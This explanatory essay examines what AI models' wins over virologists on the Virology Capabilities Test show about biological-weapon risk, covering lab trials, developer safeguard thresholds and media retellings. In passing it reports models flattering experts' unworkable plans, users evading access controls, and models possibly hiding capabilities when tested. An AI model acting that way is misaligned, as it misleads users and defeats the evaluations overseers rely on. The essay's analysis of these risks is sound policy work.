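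This changes our understanding of where most of the failures occurred. If 56 people had a sound plan, 12 successes would mean that 21% of them managed the manual work, but with 29 people the figure is 41%. More than half of the AI group never reached a sound plan for the final attempt, in some cases because the models gave them wrong advice, so a lack of manual skill can't explain those failures. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful workers.

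The reanalysis supports part of each reading. Models that outscored virologists on the VCT gave poor advice on a different task from the same field, so their test scores overstated how useful they were in 2025. But bad advice is easier for developers to fix than a novice's poor manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and that the 2025 models did much worse with badly written requests. They expect that future trials could find more uplift.

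That is a prediction about people based on how models behave. SecureBio also helped make the VCT, so it has an interest in whether the test's results matter in practice, although its analysts published evidence that high-scoring models had failed their users. A new trial would be needed to show how many more novices succeed with better advice.

### Newer models and more skilled users

No published trial appears to have tested 2026 models with novices in a laboratory. The Hindustan Times reported in May that the team behind the first trial had scheduled the results of a follow-up for later in the year. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described stronger models as a subject for future studies.

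The delay is hard to avoid. According to the post for METR, the first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work. The post estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million, and testers can rerun it on each new model. Companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. The post therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still predict practical help, and relying on the benchmarks between trials.

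The first trial also doesn't show what AI does for people who already have laboratory skills. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might gain more than novices. They can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a bad answer. They are also already much closer to being able to do harm, so a small gain for them could matter more than a large one for a beginner.

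Anthropic has tested how its models affect the plans PhD-level experts write for complex virology experiments. According to the Hindustan Times, experts who used its models Mythos and Opus worked much faster and wrote better protocols than experts with only the internet. Yet every protocol contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. When an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged it and added detail instead of suggesting another approach. The model's confident mistakes got into the plans despite the experts' years of training.

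Nobody carried out the plans, so the tests don't show whether the experts would have found the errors once they started work. A trained person can learn from a failed experiment that something in the plan is wrong, then go back to the model with a better question. Torres told the newspaper that researchers still lack good data on whether AI gives more help to people with laboratory experience or to people who are very good at using it. Trials with experts would be harder to run than the first trial. According to the post for METR, experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research with dangerous uses needs closer oversight.

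## What follows from a win over experts, and what does not?

Some readers learn that o3 outscored 94% of virologists and conclude that anyone with a chatbot can now make a biological weapon. To get from the score to the weapon, they have to assume at least five things:

- The test questions are a fair sample of the practical skill.
- People who can't check a model's answers can still use them.
- Missing knowledge is what has held attackers back.
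- An attacker can manage everything else, such as materials, equipment and secrecy.
- The developer's safeguards don't stop the user.

If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. The VCT is evidence only for the first.

### Do the questions sample the skill?

Ho and Berg are generally wary of inferring uplift from multiple-choice tests, but they make a partial exception for the VCT. They think a win over experts lends "special credibility" to the claim that models could help amateurs. They also suspect that sceptics overrate manual skill as an obstacle, since virologists who discuss the risks treat it as one of several.

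A high VCT score doesn't guarantee success on related tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that the model scored 58% on the VCT, more than two and a half times the virologists' 22.1%. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology planning exercises, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. But on another SecureBio test, which measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past DNA manufacturers' safety screening, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

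Flaws in the test may partly explain that low result. Anthropic thinks the automatic scoring can reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't, and it plans to stop using the test. That leaves a fairly good case that the VCT samples the part of a virologist's skill that can be put into words, but little evidence about the rest.

### Can people use answers they cannot check?

Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested it by asking experts and non-experts to try to develop weapons plans with it. The model tended to give optimistic plans and to reassure people that practical obstacles didn't matter, and it readily revised plans when challenged. Reviewers also found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that were guesses.

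Anthropic reports that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, and that others carried them into their plans. The scientifically trained fellows on Anthropic's staff who took part needed their own expertise even to ask useful questions. Wrong advice from the models was also partly why novices failed in the 2025 laboratory trial.

Undetected errors can compound over the course of a task. In an invented example, simpler than any real experiment, a task requires ten independent decisions and a model's advice is right 61% of the time. A person who tries the first suggestion at each decision has a less than 1% chance (0.61¹⁰) of getting all ten right.

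If the person recognises every failure and can make up to three independent tries at each decision, the chance of getting a given decision right is 1 − 0.39³, or about 94%. The chance of getting all ten right is about 54%.

| What the person can do (invented example) | Chance of getting all ten decisions right |
|---|---|
| One try at each decision | 0.7% |
| Three complete attempts, learning only at the end whether everything worked | 2% |
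| Up to three tries at each decision, noticing half of the failures | 6% |
| Up to three tries at each decision, noticing every failure | 54% |

The model's advice is equally good in every row. For a person with one try at each decision to have the same 54% chance, the model would have to be right about 94% of the time instead of 61%. A person who finds out only at the end whether everything worked would need about 110 complete attempts to reach that chance, which could take a lifetime if each attempt lasts months.

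The 61% is also the highest reported VCT score, but we can't tell from it which row applies. The VCT doesn't measure whether a user notices errors and can retry. The score also doesn't show that advice on a real decision would be right 61% of the time, because the test counts partly right answers as wrong and uses problems that an expert has already written out.

The assumption that tries are independent favors the user, because a model may repeat its mistake. Participants in Anthropic's exercise found that Mythos 5.1 kept returning to the same design however they phrased the request. If a model always gets one of the ten decisions wrong, asking it again is useless. But real users can consult a textbook or a second model, and some experiments still work after a small mistake.

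### Was missing knowledge the obstacle?

An attacker needs a good deal of knowledge, but a model that supplies it makes an attack much more likely only if a lack of knowledge was the main obstacle. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic assumes that it is, describing scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing them.

One exercise suggests that models can fill gaps in expertise, at least in planning. Anthropic and the consultancy Frontier Design Group paired five PhD-level biologists with people skilled in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists.

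The specialist teams scored slightly higher than the generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists still noticed some things the model missed, such as a conflict between several resistance genes acting on connected pathways.

Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this because every team had the model. There were also only five teams, and each included a PhD-level biologist. The exercise is therefore better evidence about a microbiologist who moves into a new field than about someone with no training.

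Even a successful attack in a paper exercise wouldn't show whether AI was the cause. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as bad news if people do well at a dangerous task both with and without AI. But it argues that safeguards on models probably wouldn't reduce the risk in that case, because people could do the task without the models.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* guesses that the first people to carry out an AI-assisted biological attack would already be almost capable of one without AI. If that is right, models could add to the danger without giving just anyone a virologist's abilities.

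### Could an attacker manage everything else?

Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say that making a synthetic virus requires well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". People also have to test a design repeatedly in the real world, which a model can't do for them by answering questions. But Ho and Berg note that many people already have access to such laboratories through their work.

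Kaelber, who researches AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses (*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, 2026). He doesn't think the tools can invent a virus from scratch, or let anyone manufacture one without access to the suppliers that ordinary biologists depend on.

But some of the other obstacles are shrinking. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists cheaper DNA synthesis, laboratory automation and AI among the developments that lower barriers to misuse. Kaelber gives the example of protein design, where about one in a thousand designs for a protein that sticks to a chosen target worked in practice in 2022, and about half did by 2025. A small team can now make progress on work that used to need a large one.

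Kaelber attributes this progress to specialised biological models, not chatbots. A chatbot's lead over virologists on the VCT is therefore a poor measure of how fast the physical work is getting easier. The lead could stay the same for years while the work became much easier.

### Do safeguards stop the user?

SecureBio tested OpenAI's recent models without their biology filters, so the scores measure what the models can do, while the public gets more restricted versions. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, and Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos.

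These filters also interfere with harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced Fable 5's blocked biology requests by about 85% but continued to block dual-use work in virology and toxicology. The public version is therefore not supposed to help someone with a failed virus experiment, however well the model does on the VCT.

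Determined users can get around access rules. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more potent.

Anthropic takes the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls", not that its models have brought biological attacks closer. These users probably had training and institutional support, so the cases show little about novices. They do show that a developer's access rules don't reliably keep out people who aren't allowed to use a model, and there may be other cases that Anthropic didn't catch.

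Protection also differs between companies. Ho and Berg examined eight AI developers in June 2025 and found no published information from four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) about whether they had tested for biological risk. The Center for AI Safety reports that xAI added safeguards because of the VCT paper. An attacker can choose the model with the weakest protection, so one careful company can't make this assumption false for the whole industry.

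### The case for acting before proof

None of the last four assumptions is certain, but people who worry about these results argue that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies precautions.

Part of the argument is about how many people have the expertise. A SecureBio speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* warns that AI could make rare expertise "commonplace". In an invented example, 500 specialists can do some dangerous piece of work today, and 100 million people can use a model. If the model brought the work within reach of only one user in 100,000, it would add 1,000 people, tripling the number who can do it.

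Specialists also work in institutions where colleagues may notice odd behaviour, unlike a person at home. This is why the Center for AI Safety wants developers to leave the most dual-use virology abilities out of public models. Under its proposal, developers would check who their customers are and still give access to researchers at institutions with proper safety procedures. The VCT paper goes further and argues that expert-level help with highly dual-use methods is itself a dual-use technology, even if nobody has yet misused it.

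A pandemic could also do enormous damage. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A measure that lowered the chance of another pandemic of that size by 0.1 percentage points would save 15,000 lives on average.

A precaution can be worthwhile even if the disaster it would prevent is unlikely. If the precaution costs *C* and would fully prevent a disaster that costs *L* and otherwise has probability *p*, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. For a disaster 10,000 times as costly as the precaution, a probability above one in 10,000 is enough.

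Waiting for conclusive proof could mean waiting for an attack. SecureBio ranks the possible evidence in four levels: theoretical arguments, tests of models, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. Only the last could be conclusive, but even then investigators would have to show that the attacker couldn't have succeeded without AI. The investigations into the 2001 anthrax letters and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo took years.

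Many specialists find these arguments persuasive. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts that Bettelheim and Owens cite, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. This is informed opinion, but the experts had no measurements of uplift that aren't available to everyone else.

The formula can mislead when *L* is large, because it appears to justify almost any precaution, even one that barely works. A filter that prevents only a tenth of the danger needs a probability ten times as high to justify the same burden as a filter that prevents all of it. That burden includes the medical research the filter blocks, and Kaelber thinks AI biology tools are on course to deliver cures before they cause harm. So the argument supports targeted, effective safeguards better than it supports broad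 bans.

### What the critics dispute

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, object to basing policy on tests with weak theory or methods. They want researchers to spell out each step by which a model would lead to physical harm, and then to run realistic studies with proper controls. Unless the steps are spelled out, nobody can tell which one a test score is evidence about. A government that makes developers run a poor test may also get compliance without learning much about the danger.

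Developers often publish too little for outsiders to judge their tests. Ho and Berg cite Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without the model's help. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. Five times 25% is 125%, which is impossible if the maximum score is 100%. Anthropic hadn't published the scoring scale, so readers couldn't tell what the threshold meant.

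Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a dangerous task could help an attacker. Ho and Berg think this risk doesn't explain all the gaps. They add that developers have an incentive to test too lightly or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions. Secrecy can therefore hide evidence of danger as easily as a weak case for concern.

Overall, Ho and Berg conclude that the tests they examined didn't provide strong evidence that language models let amateurs make biological weapons, but they don't conclude that the models were safe. The tests had shown that the danger was plausible and couldn't show much more. On that basis, they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in strengthening its safeguards.

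SecureBio's reply is mainly about cost and speed. Its author accepts most of the criticisms and adds several more, such as leaked questions and models that behave differently when they detect a test. But he thinks people who dismiss all tests of models are asking for laboratory trials that the field can't run fast enough to keep up with new releases. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't make a high score stronger evidence.

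### The rule-out test

The VCT works best as a rule-out test, so critics and defenders can agree that failing it is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but passing it doesn't show that the model has that ability.

Suppose a flying school asks applicants to name the instruments in a cockpit. An applicant who can't name any of them can't fly the aeroplane, but one who names them all may be a pilot or may just have read a book about aeroplanes.

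We can use invented numbers to show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose that, before the test, we think there is a 20% chance that a new model could give a novice dangerous help. Suppose also that 99% of models with that ability would beat the experts on the test, and 60% of models without it would too.

- If the model scores below the experts, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 0.6%.
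- If the model beats the experts, the chance rises from 20% to about 29%.

A win over experts is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A low score would have been almost conclusive evidence that it isn't, so the main effect of a win is that the developer can no longer cite a failed test to show the model is safe.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best work. Poor instructions or missing tools can lower a score, and SecureBio warns that a model may also hide what it can do. In this example, if careless testing raised the share of dangerous models that score below the experts from 1% to 20%, a model with a low score would have an 11% chance of being dangerous. SecureBio considers missing a dangerous model much worse than raising a false alarm.

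A rule-out test also stops being useful once every leading model passes it. Anthropic still treats any VCT score at or above the virologists' 22.1% as notable, but one of its own models passed that mark in June 2024. Since then, beating the experts has not distinguished one leading Anthropic model from another. Testers now need harder tasks that current models can fail in order to rule anything out.

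### What developers decided

Developers have mostly treated high scores this way when deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the evidence for this decision included the VCT and other written tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and trials in which people planned to acquire a weapon. Anthropic called the decision "precautionary and provisional" because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, but it didn't claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

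OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the product as "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give that much help. The evidence it published came largely from tests of the model, including virology troubleshooting questions.

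The third-party summary *Section 2* says that Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less weight on a yes or no at each threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. The policy still uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

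In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic is more cautious in the fuller discussion, where it writes that it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold, that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it, and that the test results suggest Mythos 5.1 "may" do so. Quoting only the summary makes the finding sound firmer than it is.

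For CB-2, Anthropic relied mainly on experts' judgement. The experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that only a world-leading expert could give. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

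Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because it produces few new ideas, has poor strategic judgement and often makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. The VCT could not have revealed the first two weaknesses because its questions don't require new ideas or strategy.

This decision rules out a level of capability, so careless testing could wrongly clear the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Perhaps fewer than ten experts took part, only three of them for chemistry. The reviewers estimate that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which may have made the model look weaker than it is. They also wanted independent experts to check Anthropic's conclusion.

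The result also depends on how the threshold is defined. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that CB-2 used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording refers to replacing a world-leading specialist, which sounds harder than helping such a team, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. In its June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

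VCT scores have not determined which model gets the strictest safeguards. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% on the version Anthropic used until recently. Yet Opus 5 has lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra protection. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, asks why Fable needs stricter filters if Opus doesn't. Anthropic says Opus has other limitations, such as wasting effort on checking its own work. On Anthropic's updated version of the test, Mythos 5 scored higher than Opus 5, 59% to 55%, but Anthropic considers neither gap meaningful.

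Anthropic applied the same two thresholds to Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model treats it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The evidence is largely that, across Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside organisations that tested it before release. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had asked for an independent check of the company's conclusion, which goes further than testing the model.

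Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model in the same family, as having CB-1 capabilities, but gave it the lighter safeguards used for Opus 5.

### Conclusions that a win over experts supports

- The model gave better answers than most of the experts who took the test, on those questions and under those conditions.
- Its developer can't point to poor test results as a reason to think that it is unable to help with this kind of work.
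- It could probably help a trained person who can describe a problem precisely and check the answer.
- Researchers have good reason to run harder tests, and trials with people.
- A developer can reasonably add safeguards before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous.

### Conclusions that it does not support

- A novice with the model can do what a virologist or a professional hacker does.
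- The model can do the whole of an expert's job.
- Advice from a model that outscored 94% of experts is right 94% of the time.
- A biological attack is now twice as likely because the model scored twice as high as the experts.
- The model with the higher score is the more dangerous one.
- The model is safe, because nobody has shown that a novice could use it to cause a catastrophe.

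## How did the claim travel from the study to the press and to legislators?

The full VCT result is that o3 outscored 94% of about three dozen virologists on written questions from their own fields. This is too long for a headline or a sentence of testimony, so people who repeat the result have to leave something out. What they omit affects whether the audience hears a claim about a test, an expert's job or what a novice can now do.

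Journalists were the first to repeat the claim, in April 2025, when Chow covered the study in a TIME exclusive and eWeek also reported on it. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards added an entry headlined *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). In December, Jassi Pannu (2025) described the result to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives as an expert witness, in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*. The result appeared again in June 2026 in the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter to US legislators, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The Decoder reported on the letter, and one of its signatories, Christine Wormuth, paraphrased the claim on the website of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the nonprofit she heads.

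| Date | Who, and to whom | Words used | What they kept or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Chow's headline, to TIME's readers | "AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab" | Written questions became lab work |
| April 2025 | Chow's first sentence | "outperform PhD-level virologists in problem-solving in wet labs" | Kept "problem-solving", but moved it into the lab |
| April 2025 | eWeek, to technology readers | "outperformed expert virologists in specialized laboratory tasks" | Questions became tasks |
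| 22 April 2025 | OECD monitor's headline | "AI Outperforms Virologists" | Dropped the test altogether |
| 22 April 2025 | OECD monitor's summary | "outperform PhD-level virologists in advanced lab troubleshooting tests" | Kept the test, dropped the scores |
| 17 December 2025 | Pannu, to a House subcommittee | "now outperform expert virologists" | Kept "some" models and named the VCT, dropped the scores |
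| 3 June 2026 | Open letter, to US legislators | "outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures" | Kept the questions and the virologists' own fields, dropped the test's name and the scores |
| June 2026 | The Decoder's headline | "AI can now coach amateur virologists" | A comparison with experts became a claim about novices |
| June 2026 | Wormuth, to policymakers and the public | "outperforms many PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory skills" | Kept "many" and the questions, turned "procedures" into "skills" |

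The headlines have the loosest wording, whatever their date, and the two versions written for legislators are more careful than TIME's, so the claim didn't simply get stronger with each retelling. But none of these phrases includes o3's score of 43.8%, from which an audience could see how often the model was wrong.

### How a written test moved into the lab

Below its headline, the TIME article makes the claim about lab work three more times. The first is the sentence about "problem-solving in wet labs" in the table. Further down, Chow writes that until then no major study had examined AI's ability to "actually conduct virology lab work", which implies that this one had. He later considers what would follow if the models are "as capable in wet lab settings as the study finds". The study did not find this, because the models only answered questions.

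Readers can correct the headline from the rest of the article. It gives the average scores and Donoughe's example of a question, in which someone has already done an experiment and wants advice. Both appear after the first paragraph, so readers who stop there miss them.

The word "practical" may have caused some of the confusion. Chow calls the VCT an "extremely difficult practical test". The VCT is a written test meant to measure practical knowledge, but in everyday English a practical test is one in which people perform the task, like the driving test that comes after the theory exam.

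Much of the claim about novices came from the experts Chow interviewed. He reports Donoughe's concern that virtually anyone now has access to an AI virology expert that "might" walk them through making a bioweapon. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told him that many more people with much less training "will be able to manage and manipulate viruses". In the sentence before that quotation, Chow goes further and writes that bad-faith actors "can now" use the models this way. The laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better on the main tasks was published ten months after Chow's article.

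TIME's print edition of 12 May 2025 ran the story as *New Lab Partner*. "Lab partner" describes the model better than "outsmarts" because it presents the model as a source of advice. But in the first sentence TIME still described the models as working in wet labs, and it changed the online version's "deadly bioweapons" to "catastrophic" ones.

eWeek made a different kind of change. It followed its opening line about laboratory tasks with a correct description of the VCT's 322 questions, but its example of a model that beat most virologists was GPT-4o. The 43.8% belongs to o3, a newer model, and TIME reported that even a preview of GPT-4.5 had done almost ten points better than GPT-4o. A reader of eWeek who used GPT-4o would have overestimated the chatbot they had.

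The OECD monitor's entry has an AI-written summary that is more accurate than its headline. The page carries a notice that its contents aren't the official view of the OECD or its member countries. Someone who cites the entry as "the OECD" can easily leave out that notice, and the name gives the claim an authority that a news digest doesn't have.

### Does the exaggeration start with journalists?

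The best-known evidence on this question comes from health research. In 2014, Petroc Sumner, a psychologist at Cardiff University, and his colleagues published *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They collected 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories about the same research. They then checked whether each press release and news story made a stronger claim than the journal article.

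They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went beyond the advice in the article, claims of cause and effect where the study had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans drawn from animal research.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release didn't |
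|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, as the last column shows, but they were far more likely to exaggerate when the university had already done so. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerating a press release won more coverage, so a university would probably lose little coverage by being careful.

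The study was observational, which limits what it can show about causes. Press officers and journalists may both be inclined to exaggerate the same findings, even if neither group influences the other. Sumner and colleagues also used the journal article as their standard, so they couldn't detect exaggeration in the article itself.

News coverage of the VCT most closely resembles coverage of the animal studies. Researchers use mice because they can't easily experiment on people, and the VCT's makers used written questions because laboratory trials are slow and expensive. In both cases, readers care about something the researchers didn't test directly, so a writer who leaves out the mice or the written questions exaggerates the finding even if every number is accurate.

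TIME got the study from the researchers as an exclusive and interviewed two of them, so a press release is not the obvious source of its wording. The warning about novices can be traced at least partly to Donoughe, but the phrase "lab work" probably can't. His quoted remarks are about whether models can "offer detailed practical assistance", which fairly describes what the VCT's questions cover, and he doesn't claim that a model did an experiment.

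According to Chow, the researchers sent the result directly to the major AI developers months before the press covered it. xAI acknowledged the paper in a risk framework in February 2025, two months before the story ran, and wrote that it would "potentially utilize" safeguards on virology questions. Anthropic had included VCT results in its system cards without proposing specific measures, and Google declined to comment. OpenAI told Chow that it had released o3 with new biological safeguards, which had caught 98.7% of unsafe conversations about biology in a thousand hours of adversarial testing.

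### What a witness told the House

Pannu, a medical doctor and assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, testified before the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 17 December 2025. In the one sentence on the VCT in her written testimony, she describes it as a test of "virology knowledge" and reports that some language models now outperform expert virologists on it. She makes no claim about how the models perform in a laboratory.

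She also told the subcommittee about tests on which the models did less well. On Humanity's Last Exam, they had improved greatly in two years but still trailed human experts. On BixBench, which tests whether AI agents can do computational biology by themselves, the models needed "significant development" before they could serve as an independent colleague. On BioLLMBench, another computational biology benchmark, the leading models had nearly reached the top score on the knowledge questions but had trouble with tasks that required them to act or to combine information. A member who read the whole page would have learned that models tended to do better at answering questions than at long pieces of work.

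One result she cites, from ABC-Bench, is closer to laboratory work than the VCT. The best models outperformed most human experts at tasks such as writing code to run robotic lab equipment and designing DNA fragments, and the researchers showed that code written by a model ran in a real laboratory. This test is a better starting point for the claim that AI beats experts "in the lab", although only someone with access to robotic lab equipment could use the code.

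When Pannu turns to risk, she says only that some of the biology information models provide "could potentially" enable a terrorist group to design and carry out an attack. She doesn't argue that because models beat virologists, novices can now do virologists' work. She also describes the safeguards that make the leading models refuse questions about weapons. TIME's opening paragraph didn't mention them.

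### What members of Congress said

In *SecureBio AI*, a review of their organisation's year, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write that the VCT was "referenced throughout" this hearing. They are well placed to follow how their own test is used, but they have an interest in showing its influence and don't name the speakers. One of the references was in Pannu's testimony.

No subcommittee member compares AI with human experts in the excerpts that the Republican majority chose for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*. John Joyce, the chairman, spoke of AI's "extraordinary promise" for patients and the need to check that safeguards were adequate. Dan Crenshaw asked how AI could be used for good. Russ Fulcher asked which parts of a presidential order on gene synthesis would stop threats, and Pannu answered that Congress could make screening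 of DNA orders mandatory. Diana Harshbarger asked about early warning signs of misuse and mentioned the "digital to physical barrier".

Harshbarger's phrase also appears in Pannu's written testimony, where it means the step at which a genetic sequence on a computer becomes actual DNA. At least in these excerpts, then, members' questions include an idea about the supply chain but not the comparison with virologists. The excerpts cover only a few exchanges from a long hearing, so members may have discussed the VCT at other points.

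Yvette Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doesn't mention the comparison in her prepared opening statement either. She mentions "a virus created by Artificial Intelligence", a much bigger claim than anything in the VCT, but only to say that the country is unprepared for a pandemic, whether AI or nature causes it. Most of her statement is about cuts to health agencies, measles and insurance premiums. Pallone (2025), the full committee's senior Democrat, began his statement for the hearing with the fight over health insurance.

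The House Science Committee took up biotechnology in September 2026. Its release, *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security*, describes letters that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, and the subcommittee chairman, Rich McCormick, sent to three federal agencies. They list the "convergence of biotechnology and artificial intelligence", gene editing and automated laboratories among several advances that bring both opportunities and risks. They cite a report by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology as their authority, and the release does not compare AI with experts.

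McCormick's subcommittee scheduled a hearing for 16 September on how to balance innovation and biosecurity. Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, previewed the hearing and summarised Senator Tom Cotton's case for the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill on sales of genetic material. Cotton argues, without mentioning AI, that scientists need genetic material to study diseases, but that somebody could use it to make a bioweapon if there are no safety standards, so the companies selling it should have to meet such standards.

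Officials also heard about the VCT in meetings that leave little public record. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio gave a national security briefing on what the leading models can do, presented to officials who make export-control policy, and briefed staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. They call it "an open question" how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. If they said so in those meetings, the officials heard a more careful claim than TIME's readers did.

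### The letter, and the sentence after the claim

In its report on the letter, The Decoder states, without attribution or quotation marks, that AI systems now outperform virologists on questions about lab procedures. The claim appears in fuller form in the letter's third paragraph, but a reader could easily take The Decoder's sentence for background that the website had added.

The letter came out on 3 June 2026, according to a reprint in the biotechnology magazine GEN (*Open Letter*, 2026). Its signatories ask legislators to make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines for making it, check what customers order and who they are. The companies would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace a dangerous sequence to its source.

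The signatories word the claim about virologists carefully, limiting it to "questions about" laboratory procedures and adding that the virologists were working in their own areas of expertise. They don't mention that the comparison was with a few dozen people, and they don't limit the claim to "most" virologists. Leaving out "most" mattered less in June 2026 than it would have a year earlier, because by then GPT-5.5 had outscored every expert who had taken the VCT.

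In the next sentence they call the evidence on what this means for present-day threats "genuinely mixed", though they think the trend is hard to dispute. They then raise the "real possibility" that AI will erode knowledge barriers. A paragraph later they write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

The list of signatories may explain this caution. It includes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who predict very rapid progress, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. A text that all of them could sign had to allow for disagreement about AI.

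The letter's signatories also include Inglesby, whom Chow interviewed, and Mueller, who runs SecureBio, both of whom had helped to spread the claim earlier. Pannu didn't sign, but she works at the centre that Inglesby directs, and Donoughe co-authored ABC-Bench, the robotics benchmark in Pannu's testimony. This overlap isn't improper, since few people specialise in AI and biosecurity. But the magazine article, the testimony and the letter probably all go back to one test, so a congressional aide who reads the claim in all three hasn't found three independent confirmations of it.

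Some signatories have commercial interests as well. Executives of Twist Bioscience and other DNA companies signed, and Pannu points out that a federal rule would keep companies that already screen from being undercut by those that don't. AI developers were asking for a duty that would fall mainly on others. Neither fact makes screening a bad idea, and a company's request for a rule is more informative when the rule binds its own product, as it would for the DNA companies.

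### What the coverage did to the letter

The Decoder leaves out the caveat about mixed evidence and instead writes that AI's lead over virologists is "raising the risk of misuse". It also reports that the signatories consider screening one of the "most effective" biosecurity measures, though they had written "best understood". The change is small, but a well-understood measure may still not work very well.

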